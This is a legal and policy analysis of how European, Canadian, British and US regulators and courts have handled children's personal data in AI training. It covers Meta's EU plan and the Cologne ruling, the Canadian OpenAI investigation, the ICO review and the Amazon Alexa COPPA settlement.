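Meta's lead regulator in the European Union is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because the company has its European headquarters there. Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train a large language model on adult users' posts. On 10 June it told users that training would begin on 26 June, the day its Brazilian policy took effect. The DPC and others raised concerns, and Meta postponed the plan.

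In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on AI models and personal data. The DPC said the main questions affected the whole industry and needed a common European answer. The Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024* on 17 December.

The Board accepted in its opinion that legitimate interests can be a lawful ground for training on personal data. It left national regulators to apply the test to each case, and did not approve or reject any company's plan. It also said that trained models are not automatically anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order remedies up to and including the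 model's deletion.

Meta then took a revised plan to the DPC, which consulted the other European regulators and made recommendations. Meta added safeguards, including a right for users to object and a process for removing some identifying details. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced a new start date of 27 May.

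Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer advice organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before training was due to start. Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The case covered only public posts, not what people typed to Meta's AI.

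### The legitimate-interests test and a birthday post

A company has to pass all three steps of the test, which are a legitimate interest, necessity and the balance of interests.

The first step is fairly easy to meet, because a commercial interest counts as long as it is lawful, clearly described and real at the time. Meta told the Cologne court that it wanted to offer an assistant that understood regional customs and could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft text and create images. It intended to start training at once, so the interest was hardly speculative. A company that collected family photographs in case they became useful one day would find this step harder to meet.

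Necessity means that the processing helps to achieve the purpose and that no equally effective method would intrude less on people's privacy. The Verbraucherzentrale suggested that Meta could instead use anonymised data, synthetic data (computer-generated examples), or only the conversations people have with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify every individual item and plainly had not done so. Meta replied that none of the alternatives would work as well, and that it needed local posts to learn how people in each region speak and live.

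The court sided with Meta. If the law required a developer to show that it needed each separate post, no developer could do so, and the Board's acceptance of legitimate interests as a ground for training would have no effect. This argument is persuasive about single items, because no individual picture in the collection, including Nora's, is necessary.

The argument works less well for a whole category of data. Meta had already decided that it could train without the accounts of 16-year-olds, so it can hardly need photographs of five-year-olds. Its better answer is that it can't reliably find all the photographs of children in adults' posts, but that argument would get weaker as detection improved.

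The third step is the balancing test, in which the GDPR gives extra weight to a child's interests because children understand less about what companies do with their data and can do less about it.

The Cologne court looked mainly at what people could reasonably have expected when they posted and how seriously the training would affect them. To assess those expectations, it used factors from *Opinion 28/2024*, including whether the data was public, what privacy settings the service offered, and whether the person had given the data directly to the company.

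The judges set the cut-off at 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start. In their view, anyone who posted publicly about themselves after that date had to expect AI training, even though Meta had put the plan on hold. The court did not think people who posted earlier could have expected it. Many of them had never heard of AI training, and social networks, including Meta's, had offered protection against scraping. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, would have preferred a cut-off of 27 May 2025.

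Nora's mother could therefore have expected this use of the birthday picture if she posted it in 2025, but not if she posted it in 2019. In either case, a five-year-old like Nora has no expectations about language models, and the court did not treat posts about other people as if those people had chosen to make them.

On the effects, the court reasoned that the posts were already visible to everyone, that search engines could find them, and that training would not normally expose anybody to new embarrassment at school or work. It also reasoned that a model consists of parameters and is not an archive, and that it will probably never reproduce a fact that appears only once in a very large dataset. The court accepted, however, that a model may memorise and repeat personal details, that people can't easily see how it uses them, and that data can be removed only to a limited extent after training.

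All this makes the effect on Nora look small, and the extraction experiments on image generators suggest that it is. But the court judged the effects in general terms, not person by person. That suits a dataset of this size, though it can easily overlook children. Most of the people affected are adults who can object for themselves, and a safeguard that works well for them may not protect a five-year-old at all.

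The right to object was decisive in the court's balancing of interests for users who had posted before June 2024. Meta had told them about the training by email and in the app, and had given them about six weeks to respond. They could also make their posts private. The court found the objection form simple enough for an average user, although the Verbraucherzentrale had reported individual failures. Nora's mother could use the form to keep the birthday picture out of the training data.

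### When the account belongs to someone else

The right to object is much less useful if Nora's grandmother posted the photograph. According to the court, an objection keeps a third person's data out of the training data only if the account holder makes it, so Nora's mother would have to persuade the grandmother to object, make the post private or take it down.

Nora's family would be worse off if a preschool had posted the picture. The court noted that institutional accounts, including those of schools and kindergartens, could not object at all, so the family would have no way of its own to keep the picture out of training while the preschool kept it public.

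The judges acknowledged that adults and institutions could post minors' data, including sensitive material such as photographs of children, and that this data could enter the training set despite Meta's precautions. They said they had taken the protection of minors into account. They also accepted that third parties could not prevent the interference with their rights if the account holder didn't act. They still found for Meta, largely because they considered the interference fairly slight with Meta's safeguards in place.

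As part of those safeguards, Meta undertook to de-identify data including full names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and vehicle registration numbers, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The de-identification did not conceal faces in photographs.

A caption like the one from the preschool in Perth, with two boys' full names, would therefore be safer than before. "Nora's fifth birthday at Grandma's" contains no full name, so it might stay in the training data unchanged, along with her face. Meta also told the court that if it had to remove data, it would leave that data out of later training runs, so that the information would gradually fade from its models. The Verbraucherzentrale did not dispute this in detail. Later training would not change copies of a model that other people had already downloaded, and Meta has released many of its Llama models for download.

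The two sides mainly disagreed about what should happen when a safeguard doesn't reach everyone. Meta argued that a developer can only apply general measures to a dataset of this kind, and that its own were reasonable: it used only public posts, excluded minors' accounts, removed identifiers and offered an objection form. The Verbraucherzentrale doubted that these measures worked in practice and said that Meta had not proved the training necessary and proportionate.

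Meta's argument is strong for adults who post about themselves. It is weaker for children who appear in other people's accounts, because they lack the most important safeguard even though the GDPR asks for the most care with children. The court could have treated pictures of children as a separate question and required Meta to show how well its precautions found them. It is perhaps understandable that the court did not halt the whole project over these pictures, since the proceedings were urgent and it had a few days to decide.

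### A diagnosis in the caption

The court had more difficulty with the sensitive-data rules. Meta's training set was certain to contain information about people's health, religion and politics. In 2023, in another case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and can't separate the contents, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole dataset even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

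Meta relied on the exception for information that people have manifestly made public. The Cologne court accepted this argument for what users had posted about themselves. It rejected the argument for what they had posted about others, such as a diagnosis that Nora's mother mentions in a caption, because nobody can waive this protection on another person's behalf.

The court then reached the result Meta wanted, but by different reasoning. In 2019 the Court of Justice had held that search engines need to apply the prohibition only after the person concerned makes a request. The Cologne judges thought the same rule should apply to AI training when a company is not deliberately looking for sensitive data. Otherwise, they said, nobody could train a large generative model in Europe, even though one of the goals of the EU's AI Act is for Europe to take a leading role in AI.

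This is the weakest part of the judgment. As the court recognised, it is much harder for a developer to remove a child's diagnosis from a trained model than for a search engine to drop a link after a complaint. The approach also depends on a request from someone who may not know that the post exists. The judges were not certain, and said that a full trial would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice.

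Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". Valentino Halim, a commercial lawyer, welcomed it as good for business but found some of the reasoning surprising. The judgment does not settle the law for the rest of Europe. It is final as an urgent ruling, but the parties can still take the dispute to a full trial, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

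### The Irish regulator in 2026

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has continued to rely mostly on talking to companies before they launch products. Its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and describes these talks as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The report has a chapter on AI and children, as well as chapters on subjects such as the right to object and data minimisation. Its definition of a legitimate-interests assessment repeats the GDPR's wording on children, so the DPC expects a company to consider children when it balances the interests involved.

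This process can change a product before anyone's data goes into it. Meta's objection form and its removal of identifiers came out of such discussions. But the process can end without a formal decision on whether the training is lawful. In that case, a parent who wants to know whether Meta may use a school's photograph has no ruling to rely on.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) was blunter about private messages, writing in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, that training AI models on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". Several unnamed companies had planned to train on data from messaging services that people connected to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for them. After talks with the regulator, the companies committed not to.

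Children can be exposed to this danger when relatives share photographs of them. Suppose Nora's mother sends Nora's birthday photograph to her grandmother in a direct message, and the grandmother lets an AI agent read her inbox to organise her appointments. The agent now has access to the photograph without Nora or her mother knowing. The statement doesn't discuss children separately, but it does raise the position of people who don't know that the person they are writing to uses such an agent.

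The statement gives the regulator's view of the law and is not a formal decision, so a company could still contest it in court. Doing so casually would be unwise, because the DPC supervises many of Europe's largest technology companies and has said it will take further action if necessary. The statement does not change the position on public posts. For AI training generally, the DPC reminds people that they have a right to opt out and encourages them to look up each company's procedure.

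### The Digital Omnibus

European governments are now considering whether to add provisions on AI training to the GDPR, as the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The package's changes to the AI Act are already in force, but its data protection changes are still a proposal.

The Commission's draft Article 88c would recognise that companies may develop and operate AI under legitimate interests. The draft wording, as reproduced by the analytics company SealMetrics, includes the familiar phrase about a data subject who is a child. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, limit the data they used, be transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object. The EU's data protection bodies saw no need for the new provision,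 according to the summary of their February 2026 joint opinion in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

The member states changed their position in the Council of the EU during the year. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of 15 April rejected the article. Accounts of the next draft, dated 21 May, conflict. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that it deleted the legitimate-interest basis for AI, while Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reported new language suggesting that AI could rely on that basis. By September a leaked draft contained a new version, Article 88bis. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October, the date of its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

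The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the September draft had removed "an exclusion for children" from the Commission's text. This overstates the Commission's proposal, because the phrase about children in Article 88c only gave their interests more weight. ETUCE acknowledges that the same phrase remains in Article 6(1)(f), the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, but considers it too vague to protect pupils, particularly because regulators in different countries interpret it differently.

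The text the Council approved still depends on Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test therefore stays, and a company training on Nora's picture would still have to take account of her age. The company would no longer have to argue that AI training can count as a legitimate interest, but few regulators dispute that anyway after *Opinion 28/2024*.

The privacy group noyb reads the text very differently. Its *AI* (2026) calls the text "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make AI companies' interests prevail almost automatically, including over people who have never been their customers and over data from decades ago. Cornelißen's reading fits the article's structure better, because a rule that refers to Article 6(1)(f) also includes its balancing test. But noyb has a point about how courts might use the article. The Cologne judges already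 gave Meta's interest more weight because of the AI Act's reference to European leadership, and a GDPR article specifically endorsing AI training would be a much stronger reason to do so. ETUCE makes a similar argument about pupils.

The right to object may also be narrower than in the Commission's version. The Council refers to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR. Under that article, people ordinarily have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. noyb says Article 21 would apply even if the new article didn't mention it.

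The Council's text might improve on the Cologne ruling for sensitive data. Cornelißen describes an exception for sensitive information that gets into training data incidentally, though a company may not collect such information on purpose. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if it couldn't, prevent it from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. The company would have to do this even without a request from Nora's family, but only if it noticed the diagnosis.

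Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Both may be right, since the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern matters such as cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and that its political groups were still far apart in early October. Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then negotiate a final text, and any of the wording about AI or children could still change.

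## ChatGPT's scraped text: the Canadian findings and the British review

A crawler copies a web page's words as well as its pictures. Suppose Nora's mother wrote on an open parenting forum that Nora had started having seizures, and asked other families to recommend a children's hospital. Without a picture, the post is no use for training an image generator, but a chatbot developer can use it as an example of informal English about a practical problem.

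In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy office began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. A month later, it and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta widened the inquiry to ChatGPT as a whole. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the text models ChatGPT used when the inquiry began. OpenAI had retired both by April 2025, but the regulators also considered the safeguards it had adopted for newer models.

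### Children in the training text

More than 99 per cent of the pre-training data came from publicly accessible web pages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. OpenAI said the data contained trillions of words. Some of it came from Common Crawl and some from the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Website owners have been able to block GPTBot since August 2023, but by then OpenAI had collected most of the text for these two models.

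According to the full joint report, which the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia also published, OpenAI removed pirated, erotic and hateful material, spam and duplicates before training. For GPT-4, it also removed websites that compile personal details. It did not filter out social media or websites aimed at children, and the regulators thought discussion forums had probably stayed in too.

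The regulators concluded that the training data "necessarily included" information relating to children. They inferred this from the kinds of website involved, because OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The inference is safe, since trillions of words from the open web would almost certainly include some about children. But it doesn't show how many children are in the data, or how often their names appear beside private information. Human Rights Watch could identify individual children in LAION's public table, but the four regulators could not do the same for ChatGPT, despite their legal powers of investigation.

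### "Publicly accessible" and "publicly available"

Companies in Canada generally need consent before collecting personal information under the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) and the laws of British Columbia and Alberta. All three laws exempt "publicly available" information, as several American state laws do, but regulations define the term, and a page does not qualify merely because anyone can open it.

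British Columbia's regulation lists sources such as directories, registries and publications, and does not mention social media. The federal office has held that social media profiles fall outside PIPEDA's exception too. In Alberta, it must be reasonable to assume that the person the information is about provided it, and no one could reasonably assume that about a five-year-old's medical history posted on a forum.

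OpenAI did not claim the exception for scraped pages, though it suggested that some licensed news articles might qualify. The limits of the exception are still in dispute. Clearview AI, the face recognition company, has challenged regulators' decisions in all three provinces. In 2025 an Alberta court struck some words from that province's regulation but kept the requirement about who provided the information. Appeals were pending when the joint report came out. The regulators expected the rulings to affect how much information counts as publicly available, but not to change their conclusion that much of OpenAI's data falls outside that category.

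### Why implied consent failed

Without an exception, OpenAI needed consent from the people mentioned in the scraped pages, and it had not asked them. It argued that they had given implied consent. It said that training brought large benefits and required a great deal of text, and that nobody could trace and notify every person mentioned. It also pointed out that its privacy policy was public and that people could opt out.

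Guidelines from the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices generally require a company to get express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The regulators found that the first two conditions applied to OpenAI's scraping.

They generally treat young people's information as sensitive, alongside information about health, money, religion and politics. This goes further than the GDPR's list of sensitive categories. The forum post about Nora would be sensitive in Canada because it concerns her health, and a post about her piano lessons would generally be sensitive too.

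OpenAI's argument about people's expectations relied on an Alberta judge's remark that those who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators thought ChatGPT was too different from a search engine for the comparison to work. A search engine led readers to the original page, whereas ChatGPT composed new text, some of it false. Hardly anyone had heard of ChatGPT when these models were trained, and some of the posts were decades old. People who did not know about the training had no reason to look for a way to opt out.

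The regulators accepted that adults who choose to post in public may have a lower expectation of privacy, but they did not extend this to children. They said that even adults keep some expectation of privacy, especially when somebody else posted the information. OpenAI replied that it could reasonably treat anything openly accessible as lawfully published. The regulators rejected that assumption, which is particularly weak for small children because they cannot agree or refuse.

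### Too much data for a legitimate purpose

All four regulators accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose, but they found that OpenAI had collected too much data. A company must also consider whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same end at a comparable cost, and whether the benefit justifies the loss of privacy.

OpenAI said it could not build a capable model in a less intrusive way. It cited an experiment in which Google trained a language model using differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one record can influence the model. Google found its model about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, and OpenAI noted that training it took much more computing power.

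The regulators replied that OpenAI could have trained its earlier models less intrusively "with innovation and forethought". As proof, they cited a tool the company had built during the investigation that masks personal details before training. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because a tool that works in 2025 may not have been feasible in 2021. The regulators themselves acknowledged that OpenAI may have faced technical hurdles.

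Children's websites would have made a better example. OpenAI was already excluding whole categories of site, so it could have added sites aimed at children to the list. This would not have caught the post about Nora and, judging by the CommonPool audit, it might not have removed many children from the training data. But it would have taken little effort, so it is hard to see why OpenAI needed to keep those sites.

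The regulators were more lenient about whether using people's chats was proportionate. OpenAI had used only a small share of them for fine-tuning, separated them from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices still found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent for this use too.

### Masking names before training

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It had also disputed the regulators' jurisdiction, partly because it had not released ChatGPT in Canada until November 2022. It still negotiated, and the most important measure it offered was the masking tool.

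The tool searches scraped pages, licensed text and users' chats for details such as names, phone numbers, home addresses and social media handles, and masks them before training. OpenAI says the tool uses context to tell private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. An opinion or a medical detail can stay once the tool has masked the identifiers that connect it to someone. In the forum post, the tool should mask Nora's name and her mother's but could leave the mention of seizures, so the model would learn how a worried parent writes about them without learning who the child is.

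This approach has an advantage for children because the tool should mask a private individual's name without needing to work out their age. A filter that removed only children's data would first have to recognise which posts were about children, and many posts do not make this clear.

Masking a name does not always make a person anonymous. A post that mentions a rare illness, a small town and twin brothers may identify a family to anyone who lives nearby. Removing the name also does not help a parent who objects to a company using her child's story at all.

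The evidence for the tool comes from OpenAI's own tests. On a public benchmark of about 300,000 artificial text samples, the tool detected 98 to 99 per cent of the personal details and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of other text. OpenAI had first fine-tuned it on a small part of the same benchmark, which probably raised its score. In a second test on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts labelled by people, the tool detected 25 per cent more identifiers than the commercial filter it replaced.

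These are good results, but artificial samples are likely to be tidier than posts on a parenting forum, where people use nicknames, misspell things and refer to "my DD" (dear daughter). The joint report gives no separate results for text about children. Even at a 1 per cent failure rate, a training set with a billion personal details would still have 10 million of them after masking.

OpenAI also keeps the raw, unmasked text. Once it no longer needs a dataset for training or for repeating experiments, it moves the data to an archive that only a few employees can open. Even if Nora's name never reaches the model, it may remain on OpenAI's servers, where a security breach could expose it.

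In their preliminary report, the regulators had recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with significant amounts of personal information, including social media and discussion forums. They also wanted OpenAI to untrain its models or demonstrate why it could not, and OpenAI replied that untraining was not currently feasible. OpenAI's final commitments do not include giving up social media or forums. For children, this is probably the regulators' largest concession in the settlement, because so much of what adults write about them is posted there.

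### The children of public figures

Only one of OpenAI's commitments specifically concerns children. The company agreed to test a safeguard for under-age relatives of public figures who are not public figures themselves. ChatGPT would refuse to give such a child's name or date of birth, even if it appears on a current web page. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* gives a deadline of 6 November 2026, six months after the report. OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly progress reports until it has met all its commitments.

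This safeguard fills a gap, because news sites may name a politician's daughter hundreds of times and a model could well memorise her name. ChatGPT can also search the web while answering, so it could find her name even if the masking tool had removed it from the training data.

But the safeguard addresses very little of the problem. Nora's parents are not public figures, so it would not apply to her. For the politician's daughter, it covers two facts, and the commitment does not mention her school or health. It limits ChatGPT's answers but not what OpenAI collects or trains on, and OpenAI promised only to test it. Children like Nora have to rely on the masking tool and on OpenAI's training of its models to refuse requests for private information, neither of which OpenAI designed specifically for children.

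### One investigation, different outcomes

The regulators agreed on most of the facts and still reached different results, because each applied its own law.

The federal office declared the matter "conditionally resolved". PIPEDA allows implied consent, and the office interpreted the law flexibly, balancing privacy against freedom of expression and business needs. It reasoned that the masking tool would greatly reduce the personal information in future training data, and that people now know more about AI and are more likely to expect companies to train it on public pages. It conceded that future datasets will probably still include information about private individuals, some of it in posts other people wrote years ago, but accepted that this may be a small share.

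Growing public awareness is a reasonable argument for implied consent from adults who keep posting, but it does little to justify using information about a five-year-old who did not write the post. Although the federal office had counted children's information as sensitive when it found the original breach, it did not consider children separately when it accepted implied consent for the future.

The British Columbia and Alberta offices left the complaint unresolved. Under their provinces' laws, consent that a person has not expressly given is valid only under specific conditions. In British Columbia, for example, the purpose must be obvious and the person must voluntarily provide the information to the organisation for that purpose. A company can instead give people notice and a reasonable chance to refuse. The people in scraped pages had not provided their information to OpenAI, and OpenAI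 had not notified them. The two offices concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data behind its models. Better masking and greater public awareness could not change this, because neither can replace the conditions in the statutes.

Nora's mother would therefore get a different answer in Vancouver than under the federal law. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Scassa notes that the federal government officially considers these laws "substantially similar", and suggests that the joint investigation starts to run into trouble here. In practice the difference has been smaller than it sounds. The provincial offices can issue orders, while the federal office can only make recommendations. But the joint report does not order OpenAI to stop scraping or to withdraw a model, and British Columbia and Alberta declined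 to rule on models they had not examined.

Quebec's regulator accepted OpenAI's measures on appropriate purposes, individual rights and accountability but left retention and consent unresolved. On retention, it objected that OpenAI had not specifically told users it would keep old data as a scientific record. On consent, it found that OpenAI had not shown that people knew what would happen to their information or had consented where the law required it. It was less absolute than the two western provinces, since it thought a well-informed person might understand that others could reuse a public post, depending on the person's age.

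Quebec's regulator also looked most closely at children. The province's law generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects information directly from a child under 14, unless the collection is clearly for the child's benefit. The regulator recommended that OpenAI take reasonable steps to ensure that its scraped sources do not disclose information about under-14s without a parent's consent, and that it not collect information if it doubts the disclosure was authorised.

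If OpenAI followed this strictly, it would have to exclude much of the open web, because a crawler can rarely tell whether a child in a post is 12 or 15, or whether a parent approved what a football club wrote. The recommendation might do less for Nora than it seems to, because her mother wrote the forum post and so presumably agreed to its publication. Quebec would still want OpenAI to check that people had clearly been told their posts could be used to train AI. The regulator has left open the possibility of issuing orders if it is not satisfied.

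Quebec also recommended that OpenAI train on ChatGPT users' chats only if those users opt in, because the province's law requires the most private setting by default. This would help teenagers who never open the settings menu.

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, said in a news release from his office that the case showed the need to modernise the country's privacy laws.

### The British review of ten developers

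Developers in the United Kingdom can argue that they have a legitimate interest in scraping instead of arguing that people consented to it. The country kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the European Union, including this legal ground and the extra weight the regulation gives to children's interests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national regulator, accepts that legitimate interests can cover scraping for generative AI if developers overcome certain hurdles, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The ICO's consultation on generative AI*.

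The ICO's main complaint was a "serious lack of transparency" about training data. Stephen Almond, its executive director of regulatory risk, described this in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), based on a consultation with more than 200 responses.

In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed their practices or promised to. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. X and xAI are not on the list because the ICO was already investigating them for possible violations.

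The two changes it describes are both to documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it uses personal data at different stages of building a model. Apple said it would add details of its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and its legitimate-interests assessment. Neither change is specifically about children, but Apple's could still matter to them, because a company that has to describe its filters may have to explain why it kept children's websites. Anthropic's update helps Nora only if her mother thinks to read the privacy policy of a company whose products she may never have used.

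The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. This admission is unusually frank for a regulator, and suggests that the ICO thinks better documentation cannot resolve all of the conflict between model training and the law. The ICO (2026) told the government in May that its plans for the next year included a code of practice on AI.

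The changes Canada's federal office obtained from OpenAI, including the promised safeguard for public figures' children, were more concrete than those reported from Britain. Neither regulator stopped a company from training on posts about children.

### How the UK Children's Code applies to training

The UK already has a code for children's data, the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code. It took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. It has 15 standards and protects everyone under 18. It applies to apps, games, social networks and other online services that children are likely to use, including services meant mainly for adults. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account when they apply data protection law, but a company does not break the law simply by departing from the Code.

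A chatbot that teenagers use for homework clearly falls within this definition. The Code requires the company to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration and collect only the data it needs for the parts of the service the child is knowingly using. Settings must be private by default, and children must be able to choose each optional use of their data separately. To answer a 15-year-old's question about fractions, the company needs the text of the question, but it doesn't need to train its next model on that text. Training therefore looks like an optional use that the company should leave off unless she turns it on. A company could reply that improving the model is part of the service, but that would be a very loose reading of the minimisation standard.

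Nora's case is different because she has never used the chatbot. The Code covers how services are designed for the children who use them, and it has no standard for collecting text about other children from elsewhere on the web. The ICO could argue that a chatbot's training data is part of its design. But Parliament also focused on users in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which requires online services likely to attract children to consider how best to protect them when they use the service.

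A teenager in Britain who types a secret into a chatbot can therefore cite the Code in her favour if the company trains on that secret without asking. If her mother posts the same secret on an open forum and a crawler copies it, the teenager has to rely on the general legitimate-interests test, under which the developer is the first to assess whether its interests outweigh hers.

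## Amazon's Alexa: children's voices and the COPPA rule

COPPA, the American children's privacy law, applies when a six-year-old talks to a speaker made for children, though it does little about scraped family photographs and forum posts. In May 2023 the US government accused Amazon of breaking this law through Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. It alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings far too long and had improved Alexa using data it should have deleted.

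### Why a child's recording is worth keeping

Speech recognition software trained on adults tends to do worse with children. A child's vocal tract is still growing, which shifts the resonant frequencies of the voice. Children's voices also vary more than adults', and children pronounce words irregularly. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) gives these reasons and reports that commercial speech engines still underperform with children.

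Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) gathers several recent results. One system had an error rate of 12 per cent for adults and 18 per cent for children aged three to five. In another set of recordings, the rates were nearly equal, at 14.7 per cent for adults and 15.0 per cent for children. In recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, the rate was between 30 and 37 per cent for adults and between 21 and 111 per cent for children, and it was highest for the youngest. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because words the software inserts count as errors.

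These results vary too much to give a single figure for the gap, and none of them comes from Alexa, which mostly receives short requests. But it is well established that speech recognition works less well for children. *ChildVox* (2026) reports that many earlier benchmarks found substantially worse performance on children's speech when the software was trained on adults. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, had markedly higher error rates for children. It suggests that one reason is that OpenAI probably trained Whisper mainly on adult speech.

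Training on recordings of children helps close the gap. *BabAR* (2026) describes a system that recognises phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. After fine-tuning on young children's speech, its error rate was more than 80 percentage points lower than that of systems trained on adults. About 55 of those points came from fewer inserted sounds, many of which the adult-trained systems had picked up from adults talking nearby. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to follow one child in a noisy room. Smart speakers have to do this too, and recordings from family homes are good training material for it.

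### What the government alleged

When an Alexa device detects its wake word, it records what it hears and saves the audio and a written transcript. Amazon sold versions for children, such as the Echo Dot Kids Edition. According to the FTC, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which contained their names, birth dates and genders and were linked to a parent's profile. Amazon used identifying codes to connect each child's recordings to the profile, so it had a record of the speaker's exact age, which scraped audio usually lacks.

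The complaint, which the Justice Department filed for the FTC, alleged three violations of COPPA:

- Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them.
- When parents did ask, Amazon deleted files in some databases but kept transcripts in others, still linked to the child's account.
- Parents did not get complete and truthful notice about deletion, which COPPA requires before a company collects anything.

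Other allegations, made under the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, concerned users of all ages. Amazon had promised users that they could delete their recordings and location data. The FTC said the company discovered in early 2018 that it was failing to delete some location data, but did not get the problem fully under control until early 2022. For at least a year, 30,000 employees could access users' voice recordings, though many had no business need to.

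According to the FTC, Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to their commands, let parents review what they had said, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The second reason has some merit, because parents might well want to keep recordings of their young children. But none of the three explains why Amazon kept transcripts after parents had asked it to delete them.

When it settled, Amazon said it disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether the allegations were true.

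### What the order did about training

A federal court entered the agreed order, which required Amazon to pay a civil penalty of $25 million, or about $31 for each child's profile. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon also had to delete any child's profile unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep it. The company had to tell parents about this change.

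The provision on training is narrower. If a customer has asked Amazon to delete voice recordings or location data, the company may not use them to create or improve any "data product". Suppose Nora has a children's Echo, and in March her mother asks Amazon to delete the recordings. Amazon can't use them to train a model in April, but the order's published terms don't require it to do anything about a model it trained on them in January. Neither the FTC's nor the Justice Department's list of the main terms includes a duty to destroy or retrain existing models, although the FTC has obtained orders to destroy models in other cases.

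If Nora's mother never asks for deletion, this provision doesn't help Nora. Amazon must still follow COPPA's general rule on how long it can keep a child's information, and must delete Nora's profile if she doesn't use it for 18 months.

Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The complaint accused Amazon of keeping recordings too long, ignoring deletion requests and misinforming parents, so his statement does not amount to a ban on training with children's voices. A company that told parents about the training, got their consent, and deleted the recordings on time and on request would have had a good defence.

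### The rule as amended in 2025

The FTC published its amendments in April 2025, and companies have had to comply with nearly all of them since 22 April 2026. *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the new rule and the FTC's reasons for adopting, changing or dropping each proposal. Four of the changes affect training on children's voices and faces.

#### Voiceprints and face templates

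Besides voice recordings, the rule now covers biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise someone, such as voiceprints, facial templates and faceprints. A company that makes a voiceprint from Nora's recording and then deletes the recording still holds her personal information. Industry groups wanted the rule to cover only identifiers that a company actually uses for recognition. The FTC refused, partly because that limit could encourage companies to collect sensitive data and store it for later.

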